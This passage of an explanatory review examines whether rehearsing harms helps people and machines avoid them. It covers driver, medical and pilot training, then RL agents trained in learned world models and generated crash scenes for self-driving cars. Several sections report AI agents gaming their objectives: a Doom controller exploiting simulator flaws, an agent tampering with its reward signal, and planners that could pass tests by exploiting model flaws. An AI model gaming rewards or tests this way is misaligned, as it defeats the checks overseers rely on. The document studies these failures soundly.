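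Over the following year, the trained drivers had 8.2 crashes per 100 drivers and the comparison group had 8.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Trained boys had about 24% fewer crashes than untrained boys, which was statistically significant. Trained girls had about 11% more than untrained girls, which was not. The results by age, in crashes per 100 drivers, were:

| Age | Boys, untrained | Boys, trained | Girls, untrained | Girls, trained |
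|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

If the result for boys is real, eight minutes of training prevented about one crash for every 40 boys, which is impressive. But there are good reasons to doubt it. The difference in the training's effect on boys and girls was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and among 16-year-old boys, the trained drivers had more crashes than the untrained ones. Boys and girls also improved by the same amount on the photographs, so it is unclear why only boys would crash less. Drivers' scores on the photographs were unrelated to their crashes. On the other hand, crashes are rare enough that even a study of this size could easily have missed an overall reduction of 15%.

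Drivers in this study practised looking for hazards and received explanations of them, but nobody rehearsed a crash. The comparison group got neither the practice nor the explanations, so the trial can't separate the effects of practice from those of instruction.

Some programs do let trainees experience the consequences of a mistake. *Latent Hazard Anticipation in Young Drivers* describes training in which learners make an error, see how to avoid it and try again. *Training for the unexpected* (Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes, 2026) studied a Dutch simulator course of about four hours that included virtual crashes, and compared its students with others who had learned on simulators that did not offer the course. The course students needed about four fewer hours of lessons on the road, and 64% passed their driving exam at the first attempt, compared with 52% of the others. However, 10% of the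 course students and 9% of the others reported an accident in their first year of driving alone.

This is weak evidence that virtual crashes don't help. The accident comparison included only 124 drivers who had taken the course, so it could have missed even a halving of the risk. Kuipers and colleagues did not assign students at random, and many of the comparison students had trained years earlier, which could also explain the difference in exam results. The lead author works for the company that makes the simulator.

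Their explanation is still plausible. They distinguish the skill of noticing a hazard from the general tendency to keep a safe margin, which they think depends more on emotion and motivation. A driver may notice that a parked van could hide a child and still not slow down. In the first year, both groups reported almost exactly the same number of traffic violations, such as speeding, so the course does not seem to have made its students more cautious.

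A trial now under way in Pennsylvania should give a clearer answer. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign about 1,000 learners aged 16 and 17 to online hazard training, professional driving lessons or an online course on vehicle maintenance and seat belts. Both online courses take about two hours, so attention and time spent can't explain a difference between them. A phone app will record how often the new drivers brake hard, mainly in their first two months of driving alone. Hard braking is only a stand-in for crashes, but the researchers will also ask about real crashes. They expect to finish in December 2027.

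### Emergency teams in hospitals

Hospital teams have to deal with emergencies their members may never have seen. In a 2015 trial, Gianni Lorello and colleagues tested whether mental practice helps. According to First10EM's *Mental Practice*, 78 doctors in specialist training took part. One group spent 20 minutes imagining a trauma case from a script, including how they would work as a team, while the other had a 20-minute lesson on trauma care. The doctors then treated a simulated patient in teams. Pharmacy Times' *Mental prep for trauma care may mitigate ER errors* reports that raters who did not know which group each team belonged to gave the mental practice teams a median teamwork score of 21.5 out of 24, compared with 19 for the others.

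Most similar trials have been less successful. Gabbott, Tennent and Snelgrove (2020), in *Effect of mental rehearsal on team performance and non‐technical skills*, found seven trials of mental rehearsal that measured teamwork in surgical or emergency care. Teamwork improved in three of them, and in each of those three something besides private imagery could explain the improvement:

- Lorello's doctors worked in pairs, and the script encouraged them to discuss how they would behave.
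- Patel and colleagues paused real operations for five minutes while the senior doctor talked the team through the next steps. Errors and delays fell, but a spoken briefing could have done this without anyone imagining anything.
- Wetzel and colleagues included rehearsal in a larger course on managing stress.

A trial by Hayter and colleagues suggests that discussion is important. Their participants also followed a script for 20 minutes and focused on managing a crisis, but each rehearsed alone, and their teamwork did not improve.

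In the remaining three trials, surgeons mostly rehearsed the steps of an operation. Their surgical technique improved in two of these trials, but their teamwork did not improve in any. People seem to get better at the skill they rehearse, with little effect on other skills.

Even for surgical technique, the evidence is mixed. *Adapting Motor Imagery Training Protocols to Surgical Education* (Goble, Raison and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 60 randomised studies of imagined movement, not all of them in surgery, and found better outcomes in 35. In a more recent trial, *Does mental imagery make a difference in virtual reality simulation training?*, a short imagery session did not reliably improve novice surgeons' performance on a virtual-reality simulator, but those who did the session handled tissue better on a simpler training device. *Cognitive simulation for the procedural skills learning of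 medical students* describes four trials that compared imagery with both a control group and another kind of training, two of which found no difference between any of the groups.

None of these team trials shows that mental rehearsal saves patients. Research on simulator training has come closer to testing whether training does. *Simulation Based team leadership training* (2020) reports a randomised trial with 79 doctors in training, whom the researchers then observed treating real trauma patients. The doctors who received the simulator training led their teams better, but their patients' care was not reliably better overall. Practice on a simulated emergency can therefore change what people do in a real one, though the trial can't separate the effect of the simulation from that of the teaching that went with it.

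### Pilots and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, but they may know in advance that an engine will fail on take-off, and even when. Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested whether such practice prepares pilots for surprises. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes their study, published in 2013. In a simulator, they presented pilots with familiar emergencies, such as stalls and engine failures, sometimes in the form they had practised and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots handled the practised versions well and similarly, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

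This study shows that practising the response to an emergency may not teach a pilot to recognise the emergency when it takes a different form. All the pilots had trained, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without training.

In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tried to solve this problem by making practice less predictable. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them had much experience with. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same scenarios several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the types of failure and varied details such as the wind, the timing and the side of the aircraft affected. They also didn't tell these pilots what would fail until they had flown each type of failure once in that block of practice.

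The pilots then took off from a new airport. The right engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Neither group had practised landing in this condition. At low speed, the pilot can no longer steer against the uneven pull of the engines. Adding power to the good engine is a natural reaction when an aircraft is too slow, but here it can make the aircraft roll out of control. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air.

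This is strong evidence for varied practice over repetitive practice, because both groups had the same amount of flying time and practised the same types of failure. According to Landman's group, a pilot can memorise the right movements if an engine always fails on the same side at the same moment. Changing these details makes the pilot work out what the failures have in common, such as how speed affects control. Mixing the failures also makes the pilot identify each one before choosing a response. This explanation resembles Hoel's idea that strange dreams stop the brain from learning a day's experience too narrowly, although the pilots' variations came from an accurate simulator.

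Between practice and the main test, the pilots also had to deal with a faulty speed indicator, a problem unrelated to what they had practised. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that varied practice helped with new combinations of familiar failures but not with an unfamiliar one, and that it had not simply made pilots calmer or more alert. The benefit therefore extended to the second of the four degrees of novelty. With ten pilots in each group, however, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit on the unrelated problem.

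The researchers also tested the pilots straight after practice, so the advantage may fade. Three pilots in the varied group had already lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice, which may have warned them of the danger, though the result held without them. The trial can't show whether variety, surprise or mixing mattered most.

Varied practice made training harder, and the pilots who received it took longer to identify failures during sessions. An airline that judged the two courses by performance in training might therefore choose the worse one.

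### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people who want to reach a goal should decide in advance when and how they will act, using a one-sentence plan of the form "If X happens, I will do Y." A driver might decide, "If I feel sleepy, I will stop at the next exit." The plan ties a response to a cue, so the person doesn't have to think of it at the time.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found a fairly large effect on whether people achieved their goals (d = 0.65). In 2024, Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom analyzed 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome.

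In a large field trial reported by Katherine Milkman and colleagues in 2011, a company sent its employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. All the reminders gave the times and places, and some also invited employees to write down the date and time when they would go. The vaccination rate was 33.1% among those who received the plain reminder and 4.2 percentage points higher among those invited to write down a date and time. Since everyone had the same information, the difference must have come from the invitation to plan. The employees planned a trip to a clinic and did not have to imagine having flu, so the trial supports rehearsing the protective action but does not show that rehearsing the harm helps.

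An if-then plan also depends on the person recognising the cue. The pilots in Casner's study had practised the right responses, but still had trouble when the emergency looked different from the ones they had practised. If nobody has foreseen a harm, nobody can specify the cue for a plan to avoid it.

### Imagining that a project has failed

A different exercise, the "premortem" popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, is meant to find those unforeseen harms. A team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed and lists the reasons. Klein argues that people who believe in a plan find it easier to criticise when they have to explain why it failed than when someone asks whether anything could go wrong.

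Much of the case for premortems goes back to experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. The increase came from treating the event as certain, not from placing it in the past. The experiments counted and classified reasons without testing whether they were right, so they don't support the claim, often made by advocates, that the technique makes people about 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome.

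In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. This might help an overconfident team, but it could also make a team with a good plan less confident.

Neither study followed real projects to see whether fewer of them failed. A longer list of reasons might lead a team to fix a serious weakness, or to spend its time on unlikely problems. There is much better evidence that if-then plans change behaviour, and a team could combine the two methods by using a premortem to find the "if" and then deciding on the "then". To test this, researchers could randomly assign teams to use a premortem, if-then plans, both or neither, and count the failures that follow.

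## Agents trained inside learned simulators

A team running a premortem has to imagine both the danger and its consequences from what its members already know. An AI agent can get the consequences from a simulator, which it can learn from recorded experience if nobody has written one. The main difficulty is getting the right dangers into the simulator.

### How an agent learns from imagined rollouts

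The method builds on Dyna and usually has four steps:

1. **Collect data.** An agent or a person acts in the real environment, and researchers record what each action led to.
2. **Fit a world model.** A neural network trains on these records. It often compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts the next list, which is cheaper than predicting every pixel.
3. **Predict reward and cost.** The model also learns how much reward each step brings. It may predict a separate safety cost too, or whether the agent has died.
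4. **Update the policy,** which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The model generates rollouts, and the agent shifts towards actions that led to high predicted reward and low predicted cost.

Many systems then return to step 1, because a better agent reaches new situations that the model has to learn about. Others skip step 4 and use the model only to compare plans before each move. This difference between learning and planning affects safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a policy trained on rollouts may no longer use the model after deployment, but can keep the biases it learned there.

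In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) showed that an agent can learn to avoid a danger by training entirely inside a learned simulator. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must survive as long as possible while monsters throw fireballs across a room. An agent first played 10,000 games at random, and the simulator learned from these to predict the next image and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers then trained solely in the simulator. In the real game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to count as solving the task.

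The controller never died in the real game while it was learning, but the random player did. That player lasted about 210 steps on average out of a possible 2,100, so nearly all of the 10,000 games must have ended in death. The model could simulate deadly fireballs because it was trained on thousands of them.

In early attempts, the controller also exploited flaws in the simulator. It moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes this case in its collection of AI systems exploiting loopholes. To counter these tricks, Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator less predictable by raising its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it picks the next situation.

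| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, which made the simulator least random, the simulated monsters never fired. A controller trained there got an almost perfect score in the simulator but did no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature made the simulator harder and improved performance in the real game, up to a point. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game, which would be unacceptable if the deaths were real.

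Later systems, especially the Dreamer series, made the method much more capable. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes a version that learned, without human examples, to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. All of its agents managed this within 100 million steps of play in the real game, where they were free to die. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which did not play the real game during training. It learned a world model from recordings, practised inside it, and became the first agent to obtain diamonds this way. It needed a hundredth of the data used by an earlier offline agent from OpenAI, and it did better than agents that only copied the recorded behaviour.

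An agent that must never experience a catastrophe needs to train without real play. Dreamer 4 trained this way, but its task was to find diamonds, and a rare danger missing from the recordings it learned from could also be missing from its practice.

### Remembering past catastrophes

An agent can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. A deep Q-network (DQN), a common kind of model-free learner, estimates the value of each action with a neural network, which it keeps retraining on stored experience. Once the agent avoids a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in that experience, the estimates drift, and the agent makes the same mistake again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

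Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. After each catastrophe, the program saves the last few situations before it in a permanent "danger" store and the earlier ones in a "safe" store. The fear model learns to tell the two apart. Its output, F, is an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that a catastrophe is close. The program subtracts this fear from the target it uses to update an action's value:

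target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action there, and λ is the weight given to the fear. Lipton and colleagues tested this in a game where the player earns up to one point per step for standing higher on a hill, but dies after going over the edge. They set λ to 40, so a fear of 0.1 subtracted 4 points, more than the player could earn in one step.

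In this game, ordinary agents kept falling off occasionally, while all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not help. The fear model also had to give its warning early enough. When the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, a model that reacted only in the last five moves was sometimes too late, so the researchers extended the danger period to 20 moves. In the Atari game Asteroids, the fear model raised scores and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, it raised scores but left the death rate about the same.

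Half of the fear model's training examples come from the danger store, however rare danger really is, so the model tends to overstate the risk, like the driver who imagines too many crashes without reweighting them. Lipton and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability ε. But with λ at 40 and ε at 0.01, that limit is 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, so the guarantee is weak when λ is large.

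An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid repeating it, as does an agent with a blacklist of past disasters.

### Acting before it is too late

Harm often becomes unavoidable before it happens, and a world model can help an agent detect the danger earlier. A driver speeding towards a pedestrian a few metres away has not hit anyone yet but can no longer stop in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a situation "irrecoverable" if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to harm. An engineer specifies the harmful states, such as a robot's head touching the ground, and the agent uses its world model to predict which actions lead to them. If the model is right, the agent can avoid a known harm even when the actions leading to it are new.

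Thomas and colleagues assume that harm follows an irrecoverable situation within H steps. In the agent's imagination, a harmful state lasts forever and costs C at every step. They show that the agent will always value a safe action above an unsafe one if:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The formula compares the most rewarding unsafe choice with the least rewarding safe one. The unsafe choice brings the maximum reward, r_max, for H steps and then a penalty of C at every later step. The safe one brings the minimum reward, r_min, forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the discount γ is 0.99 and H is 10, C must be above about 0.11. If H is 100, C must be above about 1.73, because a later penalty is discounted more.

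The experiments used four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or hitting their heads, with ten-step rollouts. The method matched or outperformed several model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. Some violations remained, and the program had to collect its first data by acting at random, before it had a model that could predict them.

A ten-step rollout may be long enough to predict a fall, but not a harm that builds up over months. Longer rollouts accumulate more errors. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time gets an entire ten-step rollout right about 90% of the time, but an entire 500-step rollout right less than 1% of the time.

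*SafeDreamer* (2023) adds a safety cost to the Dreamer approach. Its agent plans with predictions of both reward and cost, and a Lagrangian method gives cost more weight when the agent exceeds its safety limit. In Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the trained agent worked from images alone and incurred almost no safety cost. But it learned each task separately and incurred substantial safety costs while learning each one.

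### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can often recognise a harm that they would struggle to define in code. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this ability in a method called ReQueST. Their program invents short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A network called the reward model learns to predict these labels, and the agent uses it to plan. The program looks for four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

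- behaviour on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- behaviour the reward model rates highly, in case it is rewarding something bad
- behaviour it rates poorly, to collect more examples of danger
- behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled.

In one test, the agent trained in one corner of a map and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. Agents that could request labels only for places they had visited never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. This is the third degree of novelty, because the agent learned to avoid a harm from labels without ever experiencing it. A program that always gave the correct answer stood in for the person who would provide the labels.

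This success required the program to generate situations that were unrealistic according to its world model. Reddy and colleagues could control how closely the generated behaviour had to follow the model. On the map they removed this constraint, so the program could place the agent anywhere, including inside the trap. In a car-racing game, enforcing it strictly worked best, possibly because people find unrealistic images hard to judge. The program may have to go beyond its data to find an unfamiliar danger, but people must still be able to understand what it shows them.

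*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, instructed to stay safe, explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and the world model was trained on their recordings. One contractor then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the world model and drawing a curve of how good or bad each moment was, with low values near the edge. The agent chose its actions by simulating 128 random plans, starting the best one and then planning again.

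During training, this method led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of those falls were contractors' mistakes. The ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge, so the contractors must have fallen at least about 45 times. The ReQueST agent was worse at the task itself, typically collecting two apples, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

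Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model and collected new judgements. The agent was about as safe as before. This is some of the best evidence that rehearsal can teach an agent to avoid a harm missing from its own data. It worked because the model could show the agent approaching the edge, and the contractor knew it could fall. Some harms happen without such a visible approach. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

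In another version of the arena, the distance between two blocks signalled the agent's reward, and the agent was not supposed to touch them. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and largely ignored the apples. Only agents trained with ReQueST could do the task, though they still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in small arenas. Human judgement can therefore help reduce tampering too, as long as people can see it happening.

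### Adding reasons to preferences

A method published in July 2026 gives people more control over what to rehearse. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used a racing game in which the car should stay off the grass:

1. They played 600 games and trained a world model on the recordings.
2. A person drove inside the model for ten games of about 30 seconds, visiting both safe and unsafe places.
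3. The person compared 500 pairs of short clips from these drives. For each pair, they said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which they preferred.
4. A reward model learned from the answers, and the agent used it with the world model to plan its driving in the real game.

Letting a person drive saved a lot of time. ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each clip on the computer used in the study, or about four hours for its safest version, compared with five minutes of driving. The person's clips were also more varied.

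The reasons affect how strongly each answer counts. The reward model gives the two clips total scores R₁ and R₂, and predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with this probability:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If both clips are safe, the program trains P for the preferred clip towards 0.75. P reaches 0.75 when that clip scores about 1.1 points more than the other. If only one clip is safe, the program trains P towards 1. P can't reach 1 at any finite difference in scores, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

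In ten test drives, the car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and scored lower than the best car trained without reasons. A car trained on another person's answers never touched the grass in testing. The method tolerated wrong answers about which of two safe clips was better, but it failed when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

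Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons will put safety first. Their proof shows only that answers given for safety reasons have a stronger influence on training, and one of their experiments doesn't fit the claim. In a harder game with potholes and other cars, they reduced the weight of ordinary preferences while keeping the safety reasons at full strength. The agent hit fewer cars, but it drove onto the grass and into potholes more often. People had been using ordinary preferences to reject clips in which the car got close to an obstacle without hitting it, so reducing the weight of those preferences also made near misses count for less.

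### Counting the real accidents

These methods differ in where the agent's knowledge of harm comes from, and in who has the accidents.

| Method | Source of knowledge about the harm | Real harm during training |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues | The agent's own past catastrophes | Required; agents in the hill game died for up to 14 runs |
| Thomas and colleagues | States an engineer defined as unsafe | Far less than with model-free methods, but some |
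| *SafeDreamer* | A cost written into each task | Substantial on each task |
| Reddy and colleagues | Labels from a simulated person | None from the questions, possibly some from earlier random exploration |
| Rahtz and colleagues | A contractor's judgements of imagined clips | 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary learning, all by people |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | A person's preferences and reasons | None by the agent, an uncounted number in the recordings |

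Kazantzidis and colleagues report that their agent committed no violations in training, compared with about 50,000 steps on the grass for an ordinary agent. That count excludes violations by the people who made the recordings, who sometimes left the road on purpose so that the world model could learn what happens there. Their 600 games contained 600,000 steps, and if 8% of those were on grass, the people left the road about as much as the ordinary agent did. The true figure is probably lower, since they drove safely most of the time. The method also worked fairly well with only 25 recorded games, which contained 25,000 steps, half as many as the ordinary agent spent on grass. The reduction therefore seems real even when the people's violations are included.

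Leaving the road on purpose is fine in a car-racing game. For a real vehicle, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest controlled substitutes, such as stopping gently against foam barriers, or recordings of past failures. These can teach a model about collisions that people already know how to stage, but they help much less with accidents that nobody has thought of.

### Where the data run out

A world model is least reliable in situations missing from its data, which include any harm that nobody has experienced. As in Sutton's experiments, rehearsal can't reveal a danger that the model leaves out. If the recordings never show a floor giving way, an agent can rehearse crossing a rotten floor thousands of times and only become more confident that it is safe.

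Training makes this worse, because the agent looks for whatever the model rates highly. Suppose 100 untried shortcuts are all dangerous, and the model correctly predicts this for 99 but wrongly shows the last one as safe and fast. An agent that picks at random will take that shortcut 1% of the time, but an agent that picks the best-looking shortcut will take it every time. The controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's game did much the same when it found the movements that made fireballs disappear.

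A model can also fail to represent a danger that was in its data. Wang and colleagues note that some models predict only what helps the agent earn reward, and may discard facts that matter only for safety. Other models generate video that looks realistic but may get the physics wrong. Their survey therefore traces errors through six stages, from the original data to the agent's later updates. For example, a robot may lose track of an obstacle once something blocks its view, predict a clear path, choose that path and then react too late to stop. Wang and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions alone can't show that a system is safe. Researchers also have to measure what the agent does with those predictions.

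One way to limit the damage is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same data and compare their predictions. If their predictions differ about what lies behind a door, the agent has reason to be careful. A pessimistic agent plans as though the worst prediction were true. The safety guarantee that Thomas and colleagues give for imperfect models depends on planning this way, and on the predictions always including what really happens.

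In practice, planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore, so the tested version used the average prediction, which worked better but loses the guarantee. The paper also acknowledges that far from the data, the range of possible outcomes may have to be so wide that no action qualifies as safe.

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) adds a penalty for uncertainty to each predicted cost. If the model predicts a cost of 1 with an uncertainty of 3, and the weight on uncertainty is 2, the agent plans for a cost of 7. During training, the program adjusts this weight according to the costs the agent actually incurs. The method learned from less data than earlier safe methods and had fewer safety violations. But it relies on real costs to find the right level of caution, which is a problem when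 a single failure would be catastrophic.

Models in an ensemble can also agree and all be wrong. If they all learned from the same recordings, and none included an odourless gas, they may all predict that a room full of it is safe. Their agreement then gives the agent no reason to be cautious. Kazantzidis and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models, and their car still drove well when they changed the colour of only the road or only the grass. When they changed both, it drove much worse, probably because the reward models had learned that grey was good and green was bad.

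Pessimism could protect an agent from a harm that neither it nor anyone else has imagined, if the agent notices that the situation is unfamiliar. It would stay out of the gas-filled room without knowing anything about gas, but it would also stay out of safe rooms that looked equally unfamiliar. ReQueST can reduce this over-avoidance by using disagreement between reward models to decide what to ask a person, much as Plaut's agent asks its mentor for help. The person still has to recognise the danger, though, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognise.

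## Generated accidents in the training of driving systems and robots

Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on recordings in which the worst dangers rarely appear. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) gives older US averages of one crash every 480,000 miles and one fatal crash every 96 million miles. Near misses are more common, but *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical moments make up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second per hour.

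Many planners, the programs that choose a car's path, learn by imitating recorded human drivers. These recordings contain many examples of drivers keeping to their lane but very few of drivers escaping a collision. Collecting more recordings mostly adds uneventful driving, and developers can't safely stage crashes in traffic, so they generate artificial ones.

### Turning an ordinary drive into a near-crash

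One method alters a recorded drive. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, do it like this:

1. Software rebuilds the recorded street as a 3D scene in which each vehicle is a separate object.
2. It picks a point that the car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds, and another vehicle from the scene.
3. It usually plans a path that brings the other vehicle to that point at the same moment, so the recorded drive would now end in a crash.
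4. It works out a swerve or a stop that avoids the crash, which the planner will learn to copy.
5. It generates the images that the car's cameras would have recorded.

Seyam and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, instead search for the accidents that a particular planner handles worst. They first examined why a planner called DiffusionDrive crashed in simulation, and found that in 95.9% of its collisions it had detected the other vehicle but chosen the wrong path.

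Their program adjusts an attacking vehicle's steering and acceleration to put it in the planner's path. Generating camera images for every attempt would take about 4,300 hours of graphics-processor time, so they used the planner's decision network to build a substitute that takes positions on an overhead map as input instead of images. The search then took about 30 hours, and generating images of the 50 scenes they kept took another 70.

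They also discarded the 15% of attacks that no car could have escaped after a one-second delay. Under the gain-times-need rule, rehearsing those attacks would gain nothing. An attacker optimised to cause crashes may also drive in ways that no real driver would. *RCG* (2025) describes this as a common flaw in such searches and proposes basing the attacks on real crashes.

### Concentrating tests on dangerous moments

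Researchers can also use generated accidents to measure how safe a car already is. A safe car may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before it crashes often enough for anyone to estimate its crash rate. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

In the simulation, the surrounding vehicles mostly drive as people do, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network learns when and how often to trigger these moves. It trains only on moments when a crash is possible, which means discarding more than 99% of time steps.

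These tests produce far too many crashes, so Feng and colleagues reweight them, much as the driver in the earlier example had to reweight imagined disasters:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ crashᵢ × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test drives, and crashᵢ is 1 if drive i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive's events in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the harsher simulation. On a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the harsher drives and about 0.000016% of normal ones, so each crash in the harsher simulation counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash.

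Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million drives of 400 metres each in normal simulated traffic, but about 91,000 in the harsher simulation, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The researchers then drove a real car on two test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than with normal traffic.

The estimate is unbiased only for simulated normal traffic, and only if the harsher simulation can produce every crash that could happen in the normal one. Feng and colleagues varied road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather, so the method can't estimate how often the car would crash in fog. They left training on these near misses to future work.

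### Events that Waymo's cars have never met

Waymo (2026) describes a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's model produces camera images and matching lidar data, which are precise laser measurements of distance. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with furniture floating in it, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also start from a real drive and continue it differently, or convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car would have sensed.

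Waymo says that Genie 3's training on a very large and varied set of videos lets it simulate situations "never directly observed by our fleet". An elephant in the road may be new to Waymo's cars, but people have filmed elephants. Such a hazard is closest to the third degree of novelty, a harm known only from description or observation. Waymo's page gives no evidence that the model can produce a kind of hazard that no one has filmed.

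A generated elephant that looks realistic must also react realistically when a car approaches. Yang, Chitta and colleagues note in *ReSim* that world models trained only on expert driving struggle to represent dangerous driving. Such models may be least accurate just after the car makes a mistake, when accuracy matters most. Genie 3's broader training might help, but Waymo gives no measurements of whether it does.

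It is also unclear how much Waymo uses these scenes to train its cars and how much to test them. On its page, Waymo describes its cars "mastering complex scenarios" in simulation, but also presents the model as a tougher safety benchmark. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated worlds for training. Waymo's announcement does not compare crash rates with and without them.

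Other companies emphasise testing. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers specify the traffic, road and weather. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early results from the model's successor, GAIA-3, closely match results on real roads. NVIDIA presents its OmniDreams model as a way to test planning software in rare, dangerous scenes that respond to the car's actions as it drives.

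A test like this can reveal a weakness for engineers to fix, provided the simulator doesn't share that weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that the test's value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the system under test. If a company trains and tests a planner in the same world model, the planner could pass by exploiting a flaw in that model.

### The same planner with and without generated accidents

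In one of the clearest comparisons, Seyam and colleagues gave two planners extra training on 50 generated scenes mixed with ordinary driving, varying only the kind of generated scene. They then tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds real streets and adds a vehicle on a collision course. NeuroNCAP generates images by a different method from the one used in training. The figures are collision rates, averaged over three training runs except in the first row.

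| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car recovers from its own drift, no attacker | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted attackers | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks found against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks found against this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

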